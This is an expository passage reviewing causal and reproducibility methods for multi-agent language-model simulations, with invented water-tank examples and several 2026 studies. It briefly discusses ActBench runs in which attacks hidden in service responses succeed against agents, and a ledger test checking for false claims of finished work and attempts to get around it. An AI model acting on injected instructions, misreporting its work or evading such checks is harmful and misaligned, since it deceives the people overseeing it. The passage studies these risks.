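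Ferrarotti and colleagues call for such causal methods. They point out that researchers can change agents' prompts, replay their interactions and approximate what would otherwise have happened, which is much harder with people. They also warn of *interference*, where changing one agent affects the others. Standard methods for comparing treated and untreated individuals then no longer work. In the guessing game, a new prompt for one agent alters the feedback for all ten, so the sensible unit of comparison is the whole group. Two hundred groups of ten provide 200 independent observations, not 2,000. Interference also makes it hard to attribute an outcome to a particular agent.

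Because the model's parameters stay fixed, Ferrarotti and colleagues expect that a behaviour an agent picks up in a group may disappear when the agent moves elsewhere, especially if its records don't move with it.

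## Institutionalised behaviour: when a pattern becomes a lasting rule

If a behaviour disappears when an agent leaves its group, something in the group was probably keeping it going. Four ordinary words help distinguish the possibilities, though researchers use them inconsistently. The table applies them to the rota at the water tank, where agents 1 to 3 draw on odd days and agents 4 to 6 on even days.

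| Term | Why agent 4 stays away on odd days |
|---|---|
| Regularity | Habit. It would draw only on even days whatever the others did. |
| Convention | Mutual expectation. It expects the first three agents to empty the tank, and they expect it to stay away. |
| Norm | Sanction. It could get extra water by arriving early, but the others would make it miss its next turn. |
| Institution | Recorded roles and procedures. A post lists the turns and says who keeps the list, how a new agent gets a turn and how the group can change the rules. |

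A rota can have several of these supports at once. A pattern supported only by habit is not institutionalised, however long it lasts, because the group does nothing to maintain it. Any one of the other three supports can be enough to institutionalise a pattern, so the pattern need not be a full institution.

Norms also differ in who wrote them:

- **Prescribed:** the operator's prompt states the turns and the penalty. Agents that apply the penalty are following an instruction, and the norm may last only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt.
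- **Arising among agents:** the agents invent a penalty after one of them draws out of turn. They can change it without the operator, but they also have to remember it or write it down.
- **Combined:** the operator writes the turns and the agents add the penalty. The rule may then exist in two versions, one in the prompt and one on the notice board, which can drift apart.

### Coding agents that share one machine

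In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting rules among agents that compete for computer time. Each of five agents must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, without the source code. An agent has to run the program to find out what it does, but only one agent at a time can use the shared machine. In the basic setting, each agent has 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits to bid for turns of at most five minutes. A run contains up to four tasks per agent.

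To get a turn, an agent declares the place in the queue it wants, the time it needs and the price it will pay. The agents can then exchange private messages before they vote on the order. Negotiating does not use up an agent's 25 minutes, but waiting in the queue does.

Kumar and colleagues call a behaviour institutional if the agents discover the rule themselves and the rule reaches beyond the current round. Some of these behaviours, such as returning favours, protecting a reputation and forming coalitions, depend on relationships between particular agents. Others, such as making a rule for breaking ties, apply to the whole group.

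The first criterion excludes the auction, because the prompts describe it in full and instruct agents to treat price as the main signal. Agents also learn from the prompts that the same group may negotiate many times, and that earlier rounds can show what persuades the others. In the harness, a language model condenses old rounds into a digest, with instructions to preserve promises about future rounds and any agreed way of resolving ties. The agents still have to come up with the promises and most of the detail of the rules, but a summary written for another purpose might have dropped them.

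The table shows how often four institutional behaviours and one ordinary scheduling practice appeared during the first task, as a percentage of negotiation rounds. A dash means the study gives no rate.

| Model | Reciprocity | Coalition formation | Reputation | Rule-making | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 32 |
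| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | – | – | – | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | – | – | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | – | 2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | – | – | – | 15 |

The top four models score far higher than the rest. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer frontier models show more institutional behaviour than older or lightweight ones. The evidence about size is fairly consistent, since all three lightweight models score near zero, but the evidence about age is thinner because Kimi K2.6 is the only older flagship that lacks these behaviours.

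The precision of the percentages is also hard to judge. The study covers more than 1,500 trajectories across all models and settings, but neither the table of rates nor the set-up description gives the number of runs per model. If a trajectory is one agent's attempt at one task, a full run contains 20 trajectories, and 1,500 would make about 75 full runs for the whole study. Rounds within a run are not independent, because a deal made in round 3 can influence many later rounds.

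A language model read the trajectories together with economics literature and proposed more than 30 categories, which the researchers cut to 21 by hand. Three language models then acted as judges and labelled the rounds. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also among the eight models being tested. The description of the judges gives no figure for how often they agreed with one another or with people.

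The second criterion is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it with a promise that nobody keeps. Coalition loyalty, in which an agent gives up a better option to stick to a deal, is closer to evidence of a lasting rule. One agent that honoured an earlier deal explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Coalition loyalty appeared in 1% to 11% of rounds for the top four models.

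Many arrangements did not last even one run. Agents drifted into bidding wars, and the median winning bid among GLM-5.3 agents rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of a run to 625 in the last. Kumar and colleagues suspect that their design contributed to this. After each task, each agent receives a report with advice to abandon any strategy that did not lead to a finished program. No agent finished its first task, so the advice applied to everything they had tried.

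In a separate test with GLM-5.3, Kumar and colleagues removed agents' memory of earlier rounds. Reciprocity fell from 18% of rounds to zero, and coalition formation fell from 27% to zero. They conclude that agents need memory to show these behaviours. For reciprocity this is close to true by definition, since an agent can't honour a deal it doesn't remember. The result for coalition formation is more informative, because an agent with no memory of earlier rounds could still propose a deal for future ones. But the prompt for agents with no history includes an instruction to reason "from this round's information alone", which may explain part of the drop.

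### Written rules in a population that dies

The same five agents took part throughout each SCARCE run, so the study couldn't show whether a rule outlasts its founders. *TerraLingua* has constant turnover. Twenty agents start on a grid, where they look for food, exchange messages and reproduce. None lives longer than 100 time steps, and a run can last 3,000, so a rule in force throughout such a run would span at least 30 lifetimes.

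Agents can also leave texts, called artefacts, which can last indefinitely and which other agents can read, carry, edit or destroy. In one run, an agent left an artefact in which it ordered all beings to report to two "command hubs" and threatened those who did not comply. Within 100 steps, such mandates were declared outdated in another artefact. These texts show that agents argued about authority in writing, but not that anyone reported to the hubs.

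The researchers tested the role of artefacts by comparing the main condition with one in which agents could create artefacts but not see them, with five runs of each. Without visible artefacts, the groups showed less division of labour and less collective memory. A language model also traced which artefacts built on earlier ones. The longest chains it found averaged 51 links when artefacts were invisible and 175 in the main condition. Agents could not read old artefacts in the invisible condition, so a long chain does not by itself show that agents read and built on earlier artefacts. The model may have traced ideas that travelled through messages and memories, or it may have linked texts that were merely similar.

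*TerraLingua* reports that tags for cultural norms were most frequent when artefacts were invisible, at 0.63 per community. It suggests that messages alone could spread norms, but that these norms did not last. That may be right, but a count of tags doesn't measure how long a norm survived.

To produce the tags, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first reads and annotates a community's combined logs. It must quote the logs exactly for a single event, and quote at least two different time steps for a longer behaviour. An audit then compares the annotations with the logs and can correct or discard them.

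The tag for institutionalisation is the most ambitious, but it is among the least well supported because it gets much less scrutiny. It belongs to a third class, called emergence, for which the model only has to choose keywords and write a one-sentence comment. The instructions do not require a quotation, and the audit form covers only events and behaviours.

The communities can also look more durable than they are. The researchers add up interactions over the whole run, so a community may include agents whose lives never overlapped but who are linked by a chain of parents and offspring. Such a community spans generations even if it has no rule that lasts that long.

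### What a model's label can establish

*TerraLingua* also sorts individual artefacts into four categories, from routine notes to governance. An artefact that fits two categories equally well goes into the more complex one. One artefact in the institutional structures category is an "energy sharing portal", whose text invites agents to transfer energy with the "give" action. Agents could already do this, and artefacts have no physical effects in this world, so the portal is only a note unless agents shared more energy, or shared it differently, because of it.

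A model judge's label is good evidence that a log contains language people use about institutions, but weak evidence that a rule governs what agents do. The agents learned to write charters from human text, and the judge learned to recognise charters from much the same text, so adding more judges of this kind helps only a little. Claims of governance and religion on Moltbook have the same weakness when they rely on what agents wrote.

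A null model would show whether a judge is responding to what the agents say or to what they do. At the tank, a researcher could keep every post about the rota but shuffle the record of who drew water, so that the agents appear to discuss a rule they don't follow. If the judge still reports an institution, it is relying on the posts. Better evidence would be whether agents keep to their turns when they would gain from an extra draw, and what the others do after a violation.

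### Locating a property in the agents or around them

A behavioural record alone can't show whether the agents or their surroundings produced a result. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) addressed this in a simulated mining settlement by changing one at a time. The inhabitants' minds decide what to attempt. A central ledger, which the paper calls the institution, checks each attempt against the state of the world and either accepts it or refuses it with a reason.

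The researchers first changed one rule about evidence and left the agents' minds unchanged. Saboteurs cut the supports of a mine face at night, the face collapses days later, and a tribunal has to find the cause. Under the new rule, a warning about a face keeps a record of the reading it replaced, so a sudden jump prompts a closer look at the face. Across 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces, false accusations fell from 44 to 4 and correct findings rose from 35 to 75. The improvement therefore came from the institution's rule.

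Then they kept the ledger's enforcement fixed while they disabled parts of the minds, killed and reset some mid-task, fed them false testimony and replaced them all with a language model. The amount of work done collapsed and recovered, and minds that trusted the false testimony wasted roughly 900 actions per run. Five properties that the researchers had named in advance held in every run. For instance, the ledger never accepted the same work twice, and duties remained after the minds that held them were gone.

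This attributes the five properties to the ledger and much of the variation in productivity to the minds. The designers supplied the ledger's rules in code, so the result doesn't show that agents built an institution, and the rules' survival is not very surprising. The replacement minds also barely tested one of the five properties, that the ledger never accepts a false claim of finished work. By the study's count, they made 2,581 claims of finished work, and none was false. No agent searched for a way around the ledger either.

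### Three tests of persistence

The same approach works for rules that agents make themselves.

| Test | If the pattern continues | If the pattern stops |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the agents | Records, remaining agents or the harness pass it on, or the newcomers have the same habit | It depended on the original agents' habits or memories |
| Erase the shared record | Habits, private memories or expectations are enough | The record was sustaining it |
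| Remove the sanction | The agents comply for other reasons, or haven't noticed the change | The threat of a penalty was sustaining it |

For the first test, the newcomers should run on a model that does not produce the pattern by itself. The number of agents replaced at once also matters. If agents leave one at a time, those who remain can teach the newcomers, but if all six are replaced together, only the notice board and the harness remain.

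Marsden and colleagues replaced all the agents and kept the institution, but people had designed that institution. In *TerraLingua*, agents die and are replaced in every run, but their successors use the same model, so the result can't distinguish an inherited rule from a shared disposition. Kumar and colleagues did not test newcomers and list this as future work.

No study erased an established record. Kumar and colleagues and *TerraLingua* both ran versions in which agents lacked the record from the beginning, which tests whether a pattern can form without it. Once a rule exists, the agents may have learned to expect it and no longer need the text. To find out what sustains a rule, a researcher therefore has to let it develop, then delete both the record and any copies in the agents' private notes. If copies remain, the rule's survival is little evidence about whether it depends on the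 board.

None of the three studies removed a sanction either. *TerraLingua* has a tag for punishment but no condition that made punishment impossible, and Kumar and colleagues leave enforcement for later work. A penalty can deter agents without ever being applied, so they may keep following the rule until they learn that the penalty has gone. The researcher should tell them it has gone, or wait until a violation goes unpunished in front of them.

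### A designer's rule that agents enforce and amend

The hardest rules to classify are those that the designer introduces and the agents later take over. SCARCE contains an example. In round 31 of a run with Kimi K3, two agents each bid 1,000 credits for first place in the queue. The group already had an order of criteria for such ties: price, then the shorter request, then the tighter deadline, then seniority. One agent said the group had applied it since round 2, and another cited a signed version from round 28.

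The agent with the longer request also had the tighter deadline, and argued that the deadline should take priority this time. Its rival objected that it had yielded under the existing rule in round 19, even though it lost first place by doing so. The rival was enforcing the rule by appealing to precedent, and the only penalty for breaking the rule was a damaged reputation.

The priority of price comes from the prompt. The second criterion, the length of a request, comes at least partly from the prompt, which mentions it as supporting context. The third criterion compares disclosed deadlines, which goes against the designers' instruction to keep remaining deadlines private, so the agents may well have added it.

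A profile that labels each part of the rule separately avoids two mistakes. The first is calling the whole rule supplied because it grew out of the designers' auction. That would make every later amendment supplied as well, even one that reversed the original. The second is concluding that the rule now belongs to the agents because they enforce it. While the sentence about price remains in every prompt, the agents might follow it whether or not anyone enforced it. Whether the rule would survive is a separate question.

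The tank example shows how to test whether a rule survives a change of agents. Suppose the operator's prompt assigns the odd and even days, and the agents add a rule that any agent that draws out of turn misses a turn. Later they amend the rota so that two agents may swap days if both post their agreement. The operator then replaces all six agents with agents running a different model, which draws every day when run alone. The prompt still contains the original rota, which does not mention swaps, and the board contains the amended one.

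If the newcomers allow swaps and punish draws made without agreement, they are following the group's version of the rota where it differs from the operator's. If they reject swaps and ignore the penalty, they are following the prompt. To find out whether the group's version can last without the prompt's support, the operator has to delete the rota from the prompt and leave the board unchanged. If the newcomers still take turns, the rota is institutionalised, although the operator supplied its division into odd and even days.

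## Establishing the causal chain

A *causal chain* runs from the starting conditions, through what individual agents do and exchange, to the group outcome, and each step must cause the next. Even when we know that a rota is institutionalised, we need to trace this chain to learn which agents read the post that records it, what they did because of it, and whether the threat of losing a turn made any difference.

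Each link in a causal chain needs its own evidence. In another invented case, the six agents begin to ration water. A researcher proposes this chain: the tank runs low, agent 2 posts a rule that everybody takes 5 litres instead of 10, the others read the post and take less, and the tank doesn't run dry.

| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The low tank leads agent 2 to post the rule | Reruns from the same point with a full tank, to see whether agent 2 still posts it |
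| The post reaches the others | Logs of the context each agent received |
| Reading the post makes them take less | Reruns with the post removed and everything else unchanged |
| Smaller draws keep the tank from running dry | The code that updates the water level |

Reading logs and code is enough to establish two of these links. The other two concern what an agent would have done in a different situation, which no log of the original run contains.

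The chain as a whole may not hold even if each of its four links does. For example, a low tank might make only agent 2 post, while the other agents follow only posts by agent 1. On average, low water would then lead to posts and posts would lead to smaller draws, but the posts caused by low water would not reduce any agent's draw. The researcher should therefore also lower the tank while blocking the post. If the agents still take less, low water is reducing their draws by another route, most likely because each agent can see the water level itself.

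### A transcript that fits the story

The transcript of such a run would look convincing, but it wouldn't establish that the rule caused the agents to take less. Agent 2 posts the rule on day 6, agent 5 replies that this is a good idea, and everyone takes less on day 7. The transcript could look the same if all six agents had cut their draws because of the water level and agent 5's reply had no bearing on how much it took. Agent 5's own explanation doesn't establish the cause either, since an agent can write that it is following a rule and still do what it would have done without one.

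*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that research on why individual agents fail at long tasks has the same problem. Typically, a person or a language model reads finished transcripts and labels each with a cause of failure. One catalogue of such causes, MAST, contains 14 failure modes derived from 150 transcripts, but its researchers also found that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs", so these may not be what causes runs to fail. Another method, AgentLocate, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. That definition is causal, but the method uses a model to judge which step it was instead of correcting the step and running the agent again.

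Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how labels can mislead. They use ActBench, a collection of agent runs in which some of the material an agent reads contains an attack. In 84.9% of the runs where an attack succeeded, it had arrived in a response from an online service rather than in local files, memory or tool descriptions. That figure mostly reflects how the benchmark was built, because its designers had put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. After adjusting for the type of risk and attack, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate an odds ratio of 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data don't show that service responses are more or less dangerous than the other sources.

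### A two-by-two comparison

A researcher can also draw the wrong conclusion from an intervention by looking at only one of its results. In this invented example, only some prompts include the hint "Water may run short". Some agents share a tank and a notice board in groups of six, and others run alone with a private tank. After ten days, the researcher checks whether a rationing rule has appeared.

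| | Groups in contact | Isolated agents | Added by contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Without the hint | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

Without the hint, 60% of the groups invented rationing, compared with only 10% of isolated agents. This is much better evidence of an effect of interaction than the 90% of groups that did so with the hint, which a researcher looking for a striking result would probably report. The 90% figure is the weakest evidence because nearly as many agents ration alone in that condition.

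The hint also limits how much contact can increase rationing. With the hint, 85% of isolated agents already ration, so contact could add at most 15 percentage points, and it adds a third of that. Without the hint, contact could add up to 90 points, and it adds more than half of that. The small difference in the top row therefore doesn't prove that the agents ignored one another. They may have persuaded each other to do something that most of them would have done anyway.

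The number of runs also matters. With 100 groups and 100 isolated agents in each row, the 95% interval for the 5-point difference is about −4 to 14 points, so contact may have had no effect. The interval for the 50-point difference is about 39 to 61 points.

The comparison is also fair only if "a rule has appeared" means the same thing for a group as for one agent. If the researcher counts a group as soon as any member writes a rule down, six isolated agents, each with a 10% chance, would produce at least one rule in 47% of cases (1 − 0.9⁶). Contact would then add 13 points without the hint instead of 50. If all six members have to ration, six isolated agents with the hint would meet that standard in 38% of cases (0.85⁶), and contact would add 52 points instead of 5. The researcher can avoid this problem by choosing one member of each group in advance and recording only whether that agent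 is rationing, as the table assumes.

### Continuing from a saved state

The two-by-two comparison gives average effects over whole runs. To find out whether a particular post mattered on day 6, a researcher needs to continue the run from a state saved that day, with one thing changed. A run continued this way is an *executed counterfactual*, as opposed to a judgement of what would have happened.

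Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should provide this kind of evidence or use an estimation method that others have validated against it. The researcher freezes the run at some step, including the environment and software state, changes only the history that the agent sees, and lets the same agent continue. The researcher then compares the result with continuations from the unedited history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four ways to alter the history. The examples from the tank are invented.

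| Alteration | What changes | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Errors are corrected, or an ideal history replaces the real one | Agent 4's notes now give the correct water level for day 3 |
| Provenance swap | The same words appear to come from a different source | Agent 2's proposal appears as agent 4's own earlier note |
| Placebo history | Harmless text of the same length replaces the original | Small talk replaces the discussion of rationing |
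| Counterfactual injection | An error, outdated value or summary appears where there was none | A note claims that the tank is full when it is nearly empty |

Each alteration can rule out a different explanation. If agent 4 stops rationing under the placebo history, the length of its history can't explain the change. If it follows the proposal only when the words appear to be its own, the apparent source matters as well as the content.

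Such edits can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on repeated social dilemmas in which Jiayuan Liu and colleagues replaced most of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation. This raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. In another experiment, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues relabelled identical wrong claims as the model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or memory. Relabelling alone raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

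Editing an agent's history while keeping the world fixed measures only the effect of having an event in its record, given that the event happened. Suppose agent 4 wrongly drained the tank on day 5, and the researcher deletes the mistake from its record. The tank is still empty, so the agent's history no longer matches its surroundings. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the researcher has to go back to before day 5 or change both the record and the tank.

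### Whether the restored run is the same run

An executed counterfactual is informative only if the saved state restores the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this at 24 points in a benchmark where tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added randomness. They saved the state at each point, restored five copies and compared how the copies continued. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

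The restored copies differed from the live run because the snapshot didn't record the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Programs usually draw random numbers from a fixed sequence determined by a starting number, the seed. Each copy started again from the beginning of the sequence, so the copies drew the same numbers as one another, but not the numbers that the live run drew next. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, the differences from the live run disappeared at both failure rates.

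Checking copies against each other is therefore not enough. At least one comparison has to be with the live run or with a run rebuilt from the beginning. The final grade is also a poor check. It never differed in these tests, because the script kept retrying until a tool worked, so a researcher who compared only the grades would have concluded that the restored runs were perfect copies.

The test used no language model, so it doesn't show how much such errors would change the behaviour of real agents. Exact replay may also be impossible with commercial models. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, the answers differed in all four comparisons. Their standard allows for this by letting the researcher run many continuations from each state and check that the restored and original runs lead to similar distributions of results,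 within a margin set in advance.

The standard is still a proposal, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp do not fully apply it in either of the two measurements they report. They found several existing methods that rerun agents from an intermediate point, but none with a reported, measured check of the replay.

### From one agent's history to a group

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard concerns the histories of individual agents, although some of the methods they discuss were developed for multi-agent systems. Extending it to groups is a fairly natural inference. A group's saved state would have to include every agent's memory, the shared environment, undelivered messages, the order in which the harness will call the agents next, and all the random sequences.

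In a multi-agent system, the researcher must also decide whose history to edit. If the researcher deletes agent 2's post from agent 4's memory but leaves it on the board, agent 4 will soon read it again. Deleting the post everywhere tests whether it mattered to the group, while deleting it only from everything agent 4 sees tests whether it mattered to agent 4. After deleting it only for agent 4, the researcher can let the other agents react to whatever agent 4 does differently, which measures the whole effect of the edit. Replaying the other agents' recorded messages instead isolates agent 4's response, but may leave them answering remarks that agent 4 never made.

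Repeated continuations without any edit are essential because runs of the same group diverge even when nothing is changed. Suppose a researcher restores the group's state from day 6 and continues 20 times with agent 2's post and 20 times with small talk in its place. If rationing follows in 17 runs with the post and 15 without it, there is little evidence that the post mattered, even though it seemed central in the transcript.

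### Adding a mechanism on purpose

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction and add a proposed cause to see what it produces. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* does this with RePair, a method that represents each candidate mechanism as one sentence at the end of every agent's profile. The researchers run the group with and without the sentence, keeping the model, the other text and the initial conditions the same. For each matched pair they calculate

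δ = σ (Y_rule − Y_baseline),

where Y is the group outcome. The sign σ is +1 if they predicted that the rule would raise the outcome and −1 if they predicted a fall, so a positive δ always means a change in the predicted direction. They then average over many pairs.

One of the four simulations has 32 households on a mid-century American street. The outcome is the gap between the rates at which white and Black households leave, which was 2.4 percentage points per half-year in the baseline. Adding a sentence about not wanting to live where most neighbours belong to another group widened the gap to 6.0 points.

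Before testing any rules, the researchers adjusted the simulation so that the relevant behaviour could occur. When households could take any number of actions, they mostly chatted and followed their routines, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six runs. When each household had to pick one action, they appeared in all six. This precaution was sensible, but it means the size of an effect depends partly on which actions the designers made available.

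The experiment shows that households *instructed* to have this preference produce a wider gap in this simulated street, but it doesn't show that the preference explains the 2.4-point gap that was there without the instruction.

### Different models and wordings

A single sentence can also have effects that have little to do with its meaning. To check this, the researchers used a game in which four agents repeatedly receive 20 credits and decide how many to put into a shared project. They tested five rules on four models, with 26 wordings of each rule, in 268 matched sets of runs. In the baseline, agents contributed something in 84.8% of their decisions. Four of the rules had these effects:

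| Rule added | Change in decisions to contribute | How stable the effect was |
|---|---|---|
| Take whatever leaves you the most credits | −78.6 points | Every wording lowered contributions |
| Contribute about as much as you expect from others | +12.0 points | About two-thirds of the effect disappeared when the sentence moved near the start of the profile |
| Dislike ending up with less than the others | +0.4 points | Half the wordings worked against the prediction |
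| Be willing to pay to make a point | −2.7 points | Moving the sentence made little difference |

A study that tested only one wording of the third rule could have reported a clear rise or a clear fall. Only the first rule, which is close to an instruction not to contribute, led to the same conclusion with all four models and all wordings. Results for the other rules varied by model.

The last row shows why each link needs separate evidence. The game lets agents pay to punish one another, and economists have proposed that punishment sustains cooperation. The added sentence increased punishment from 6.7 to about 22 acts per run. But agents then contributed slightly less often, although the average amount rose by 1.45 credits. The results therefore support the link from the added sentence to punishment, but not the link from punishment to more frequent contributions.

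Another of the simulations produced a result much like the top row of the invented two-by-two table. Sixteen agents played in groups of four, changed groups after each round, and saw what their previous group had contributed. A sentence telling agents that they tend to do what people around them were doing raised average contributions by 1.76 credits. Most of this increase was already present in the first round, before agents had seen each other's contributions, so that part could not have come from cooperation spreading between them. Agents given the sentence contributed 7.3 credits in that round, compared with 5.7 in the baseline. Later rounds may still have involved some copying, but testing that would require changing what the agents can see.

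The timing of events in a transcript can rule out an explanation. A transcript that is consistent with the explanation gives weaker support, because other processes could have produced the same record. Similarly, information measures can detect that agents' behaviour is related without identifying the link responsible.

### Inferring a chain from many runs

RePair needs a researcher to propose the mechanisms. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to automate more of the work with *CAMO*, in which five language-model agents look for the causes of a chosen group outcome. The agents read background material, suggest factors that might matter and calculate them from the simulation's records. A factor can be a quantity the simulation logs directly, such as the number of messages, or one computed from the logs, such as a ratio or a rolling average.

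CAMO then searches for the outcome's *Markov boundary*, the smallest set of factors that contains all the information the available factors have about the outcome. Suppose the outcome is the tank's level on the last day. If the starting level and the total amount drawn determine it, the number of posts about rationing adds no information about it once those two are known. The posts may still be an important cause, but they act through the amount drawn. CAMO therefore also builds an explanatory graph that traces the boundary back to agents' basic behaviour and the environment's settings.

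Records alone often don't show which of two linked factors causes the other. If agents talk more about shortages when water is low, the low water may prompt the talk, or the talk may prompt agents to rush to fill up, which lowers the water. CAMO can write a script that sets one factor to a chosen value, run matched simulations and check whether the other factor changes. If setting the water level low produces more talk, the level is a cause of the talk.

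Yu and colleagues first tested CAMO on a simulated food-delivery platform whose causal structure they had built. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, CAMO found every true link between the logged factors and added one false one. The best of the ten other methods made three errors. With a smaller DeepSeek model, CAMO added nine false links, so the result depends considerably on the model used. In two other simulations, where nobody knew the true structure, about 60% of CAMO's top five suggestions for changing an outcome were effective.

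Several assumptions have to hold before such a graph can support a causal claim:

- **The records contain the important common causes.** If the agents read weather reports that nobody logged, news of a drought could make them both discuss rationing and take less water. CAMO might then draw a link from the discussion to the smaller draws.
- **An intervention changes only its target.** Yu and colleagues start paired runs from the same state, with the same seeds, and hold everything else fixed. This is easy for a water level and much harder for "how cautious the agents are", because a prompt that makes agents cautious may also make them talk more.
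- **The proposed factors include the right ones.** Without the two agents that propose and organise hypotheses, CAMO found none of the factors in the true boundary. It therefore relies heavily on what its language models know or can look up about similar situations.
- **The simulation is the system of interest.** The graph describes causes inside the simulator, and they may not operate anywhere else.

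A Markov boundary is a set of good predictors, which can include effects as well as causes. For example, complaints about an empty tank predict that it ran dry, but stopping the complaints won't refill it. CAMO's interventions turn this predictive summary into evidence about causes, at least for the links it tests.

### Dividing credit among agents

People also often ask which agent drove a group outcome. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Aumann–Shapley attribution to answer this, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among its contributors.

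The method starts with everyone's activity at a baseline, usually zero, and raises all of it in proportion until it reaches the observed values. Along the way, each agent receives credit for the part of the increase in the outcome that comes from its own activity. If z_i is agent i's activity, z⁰ is the baseline and f is the outcome, the credit is

φ_i = (z_i − z⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂z_i dτ.

Here τ is how far all the agents have moved from the baseline towards their observed activity, and ∂f/∂z_i is the rate at which the outcome changes at that point as agent i's activity increases. The credits add up to the total change in the outcome.

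In a small example from the paper, three agents have activity levels of 1, 1 and 2, and the outcome depends on pairs of agents. Each pair adds the product of its members' levels to the outcome, and the method splits that product equally between the two agents.

| Pair | Product | Credit for each member |
|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 |

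Agents 1 and 2 get 1.5 each and agent 3 gets 2, which makes their shares 30%, 30% and 40%. If a study leaves out agent 2, only the pair of agents 1 and 3 remains, so each gets 50%. No single correction factor recovers the original shares, because agent 1's share grew by two-thirds and agent 3's by only a quarter. The paper proves that one factor is always enough when the outcome is an average of separate individual contributions, and gives examples where it fails because agents' contributions depend on each other.

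### Small panels and large populations

The same paper compares small and large samples using two weeks of public data from the social network Bluesky, with about 1.67 million users. It assigns users credit for the activity around a topic, using a measure that combines followers, posts and replies. In the full population, the 10% of users with the most followers received 24% of the credit for one technology topic. In panels of 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, users from that top 10% received 48%. Because the data come from a human social network, the result suggests that simulations with language-model agents may show a similar effect, but does not measure it in them.

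The researchers chose these panels to imitate how designers often select agents for small simulations. Predictably, a panel with too many prominent users gives those users too much credit, and the researchers acknowledge that most of the shift comes from how they selected the panel. Random panels of 100 did not similarly inflate the top users' share, but they usually gave the top 1% too little credit. A simulation built around a few influential characters will therefore tend to show that such characters matter, while a small random simulation may not include any.

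### Credit without a mechanism

Even when credit is assigned correctly, it doesn't explain how an outcome came about. In the Bluesky calculation, an account with many followers receives some credit for a topic even if it never posted about it, because followers are part of the formula. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* states that when it describes an agent as having driven an outcome, this is "not a claim of counterfactual causation". The method can handle a million agents in about nine milliseconds because it doesn't rerun anything. It takes the recorded activity and a formula for the outcome, neither of which contains information about who read or copied whom.

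Removing an agent and rerunning the group comes closer to testing for a cause, but it too can miss the mechanism. Suppose agent 2 posts the rationing rule and the others follow it. When the researcher removes agent 2, agent 5 posts the same rule a day later. Agent 2's presence made almost no difference to whether the group rationed, but the others may still have acted on its post in the original run. A researcher can also understand a mechanism without singling out any agent. In the naming game, for instance, no agent leads the population to agreement.

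To stop the rationing, an operator needs to know how the rule arises more than how much credit each agent gets for it. If low water prompts any agent to propose the rule, switching off agent 2 because it has the highest score would delay the rule by only a day. Keeping the tank fuller might prevent the proposal.

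## Reporting standards and reproducibility

Anyone who doubts that low water leads agents to propose rationing will want to see it happen again. That can mean three different things:

- **Rerunning the same files.** Another researcher runs the original code, prompts and settings on the same model. If no rule appears, the first result may have been luck, or something may have changed that the files don't control.
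- **Rebuilding the system from its description.** The researcher writes new code using only the published account. If no rule appears, the account may omit something important, or the original code may contain a mistake that the new code lacks.
- **Finding the result with other models.** The researcher keeps the design and changes the language model. If no rule appears, the original result may still be correct, but only for some models.

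A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a bug makes the tank look emptier than it is, rerunning the files will reproduce the rationing every time, but a researcher who rebuilds the system correctly may never see the rationing.

Simulations were difficult to rebuild long before language models. *VISA* (He, 2026) reviews several attempts to rebuild conventional ones. In an early comparison, separate implementations of the same model could broadly agree but still give different numbers, often because of small differences such as the order in which agents act. Later studies found that publications often left out this kind of detail, even when their authors had guidelines to follow.

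### The ODD protocol

The best-known remedy is the ODD protocol, in which modellers also distinguish results that are imposed from those that arise from behaviour. Volker Grimm and colleagues published it in 2006, originally for ecology, and revised it in 2010 and 2020. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) presents the latest version, which has seven elements: the model's purpose, its entities and variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting state, the input data and the submodels. The submodels give the agents' rules and equations in enough detail for a reader to reimplement the program. In *Describing simulation experiments*, Grimm (2020) recommends covering experiments, calibration and analysis in a section separate from the ODD description.

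Grimm and colleagues noticed that modellers tend to describe the model they have in mind rather than the program they wrote. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does".

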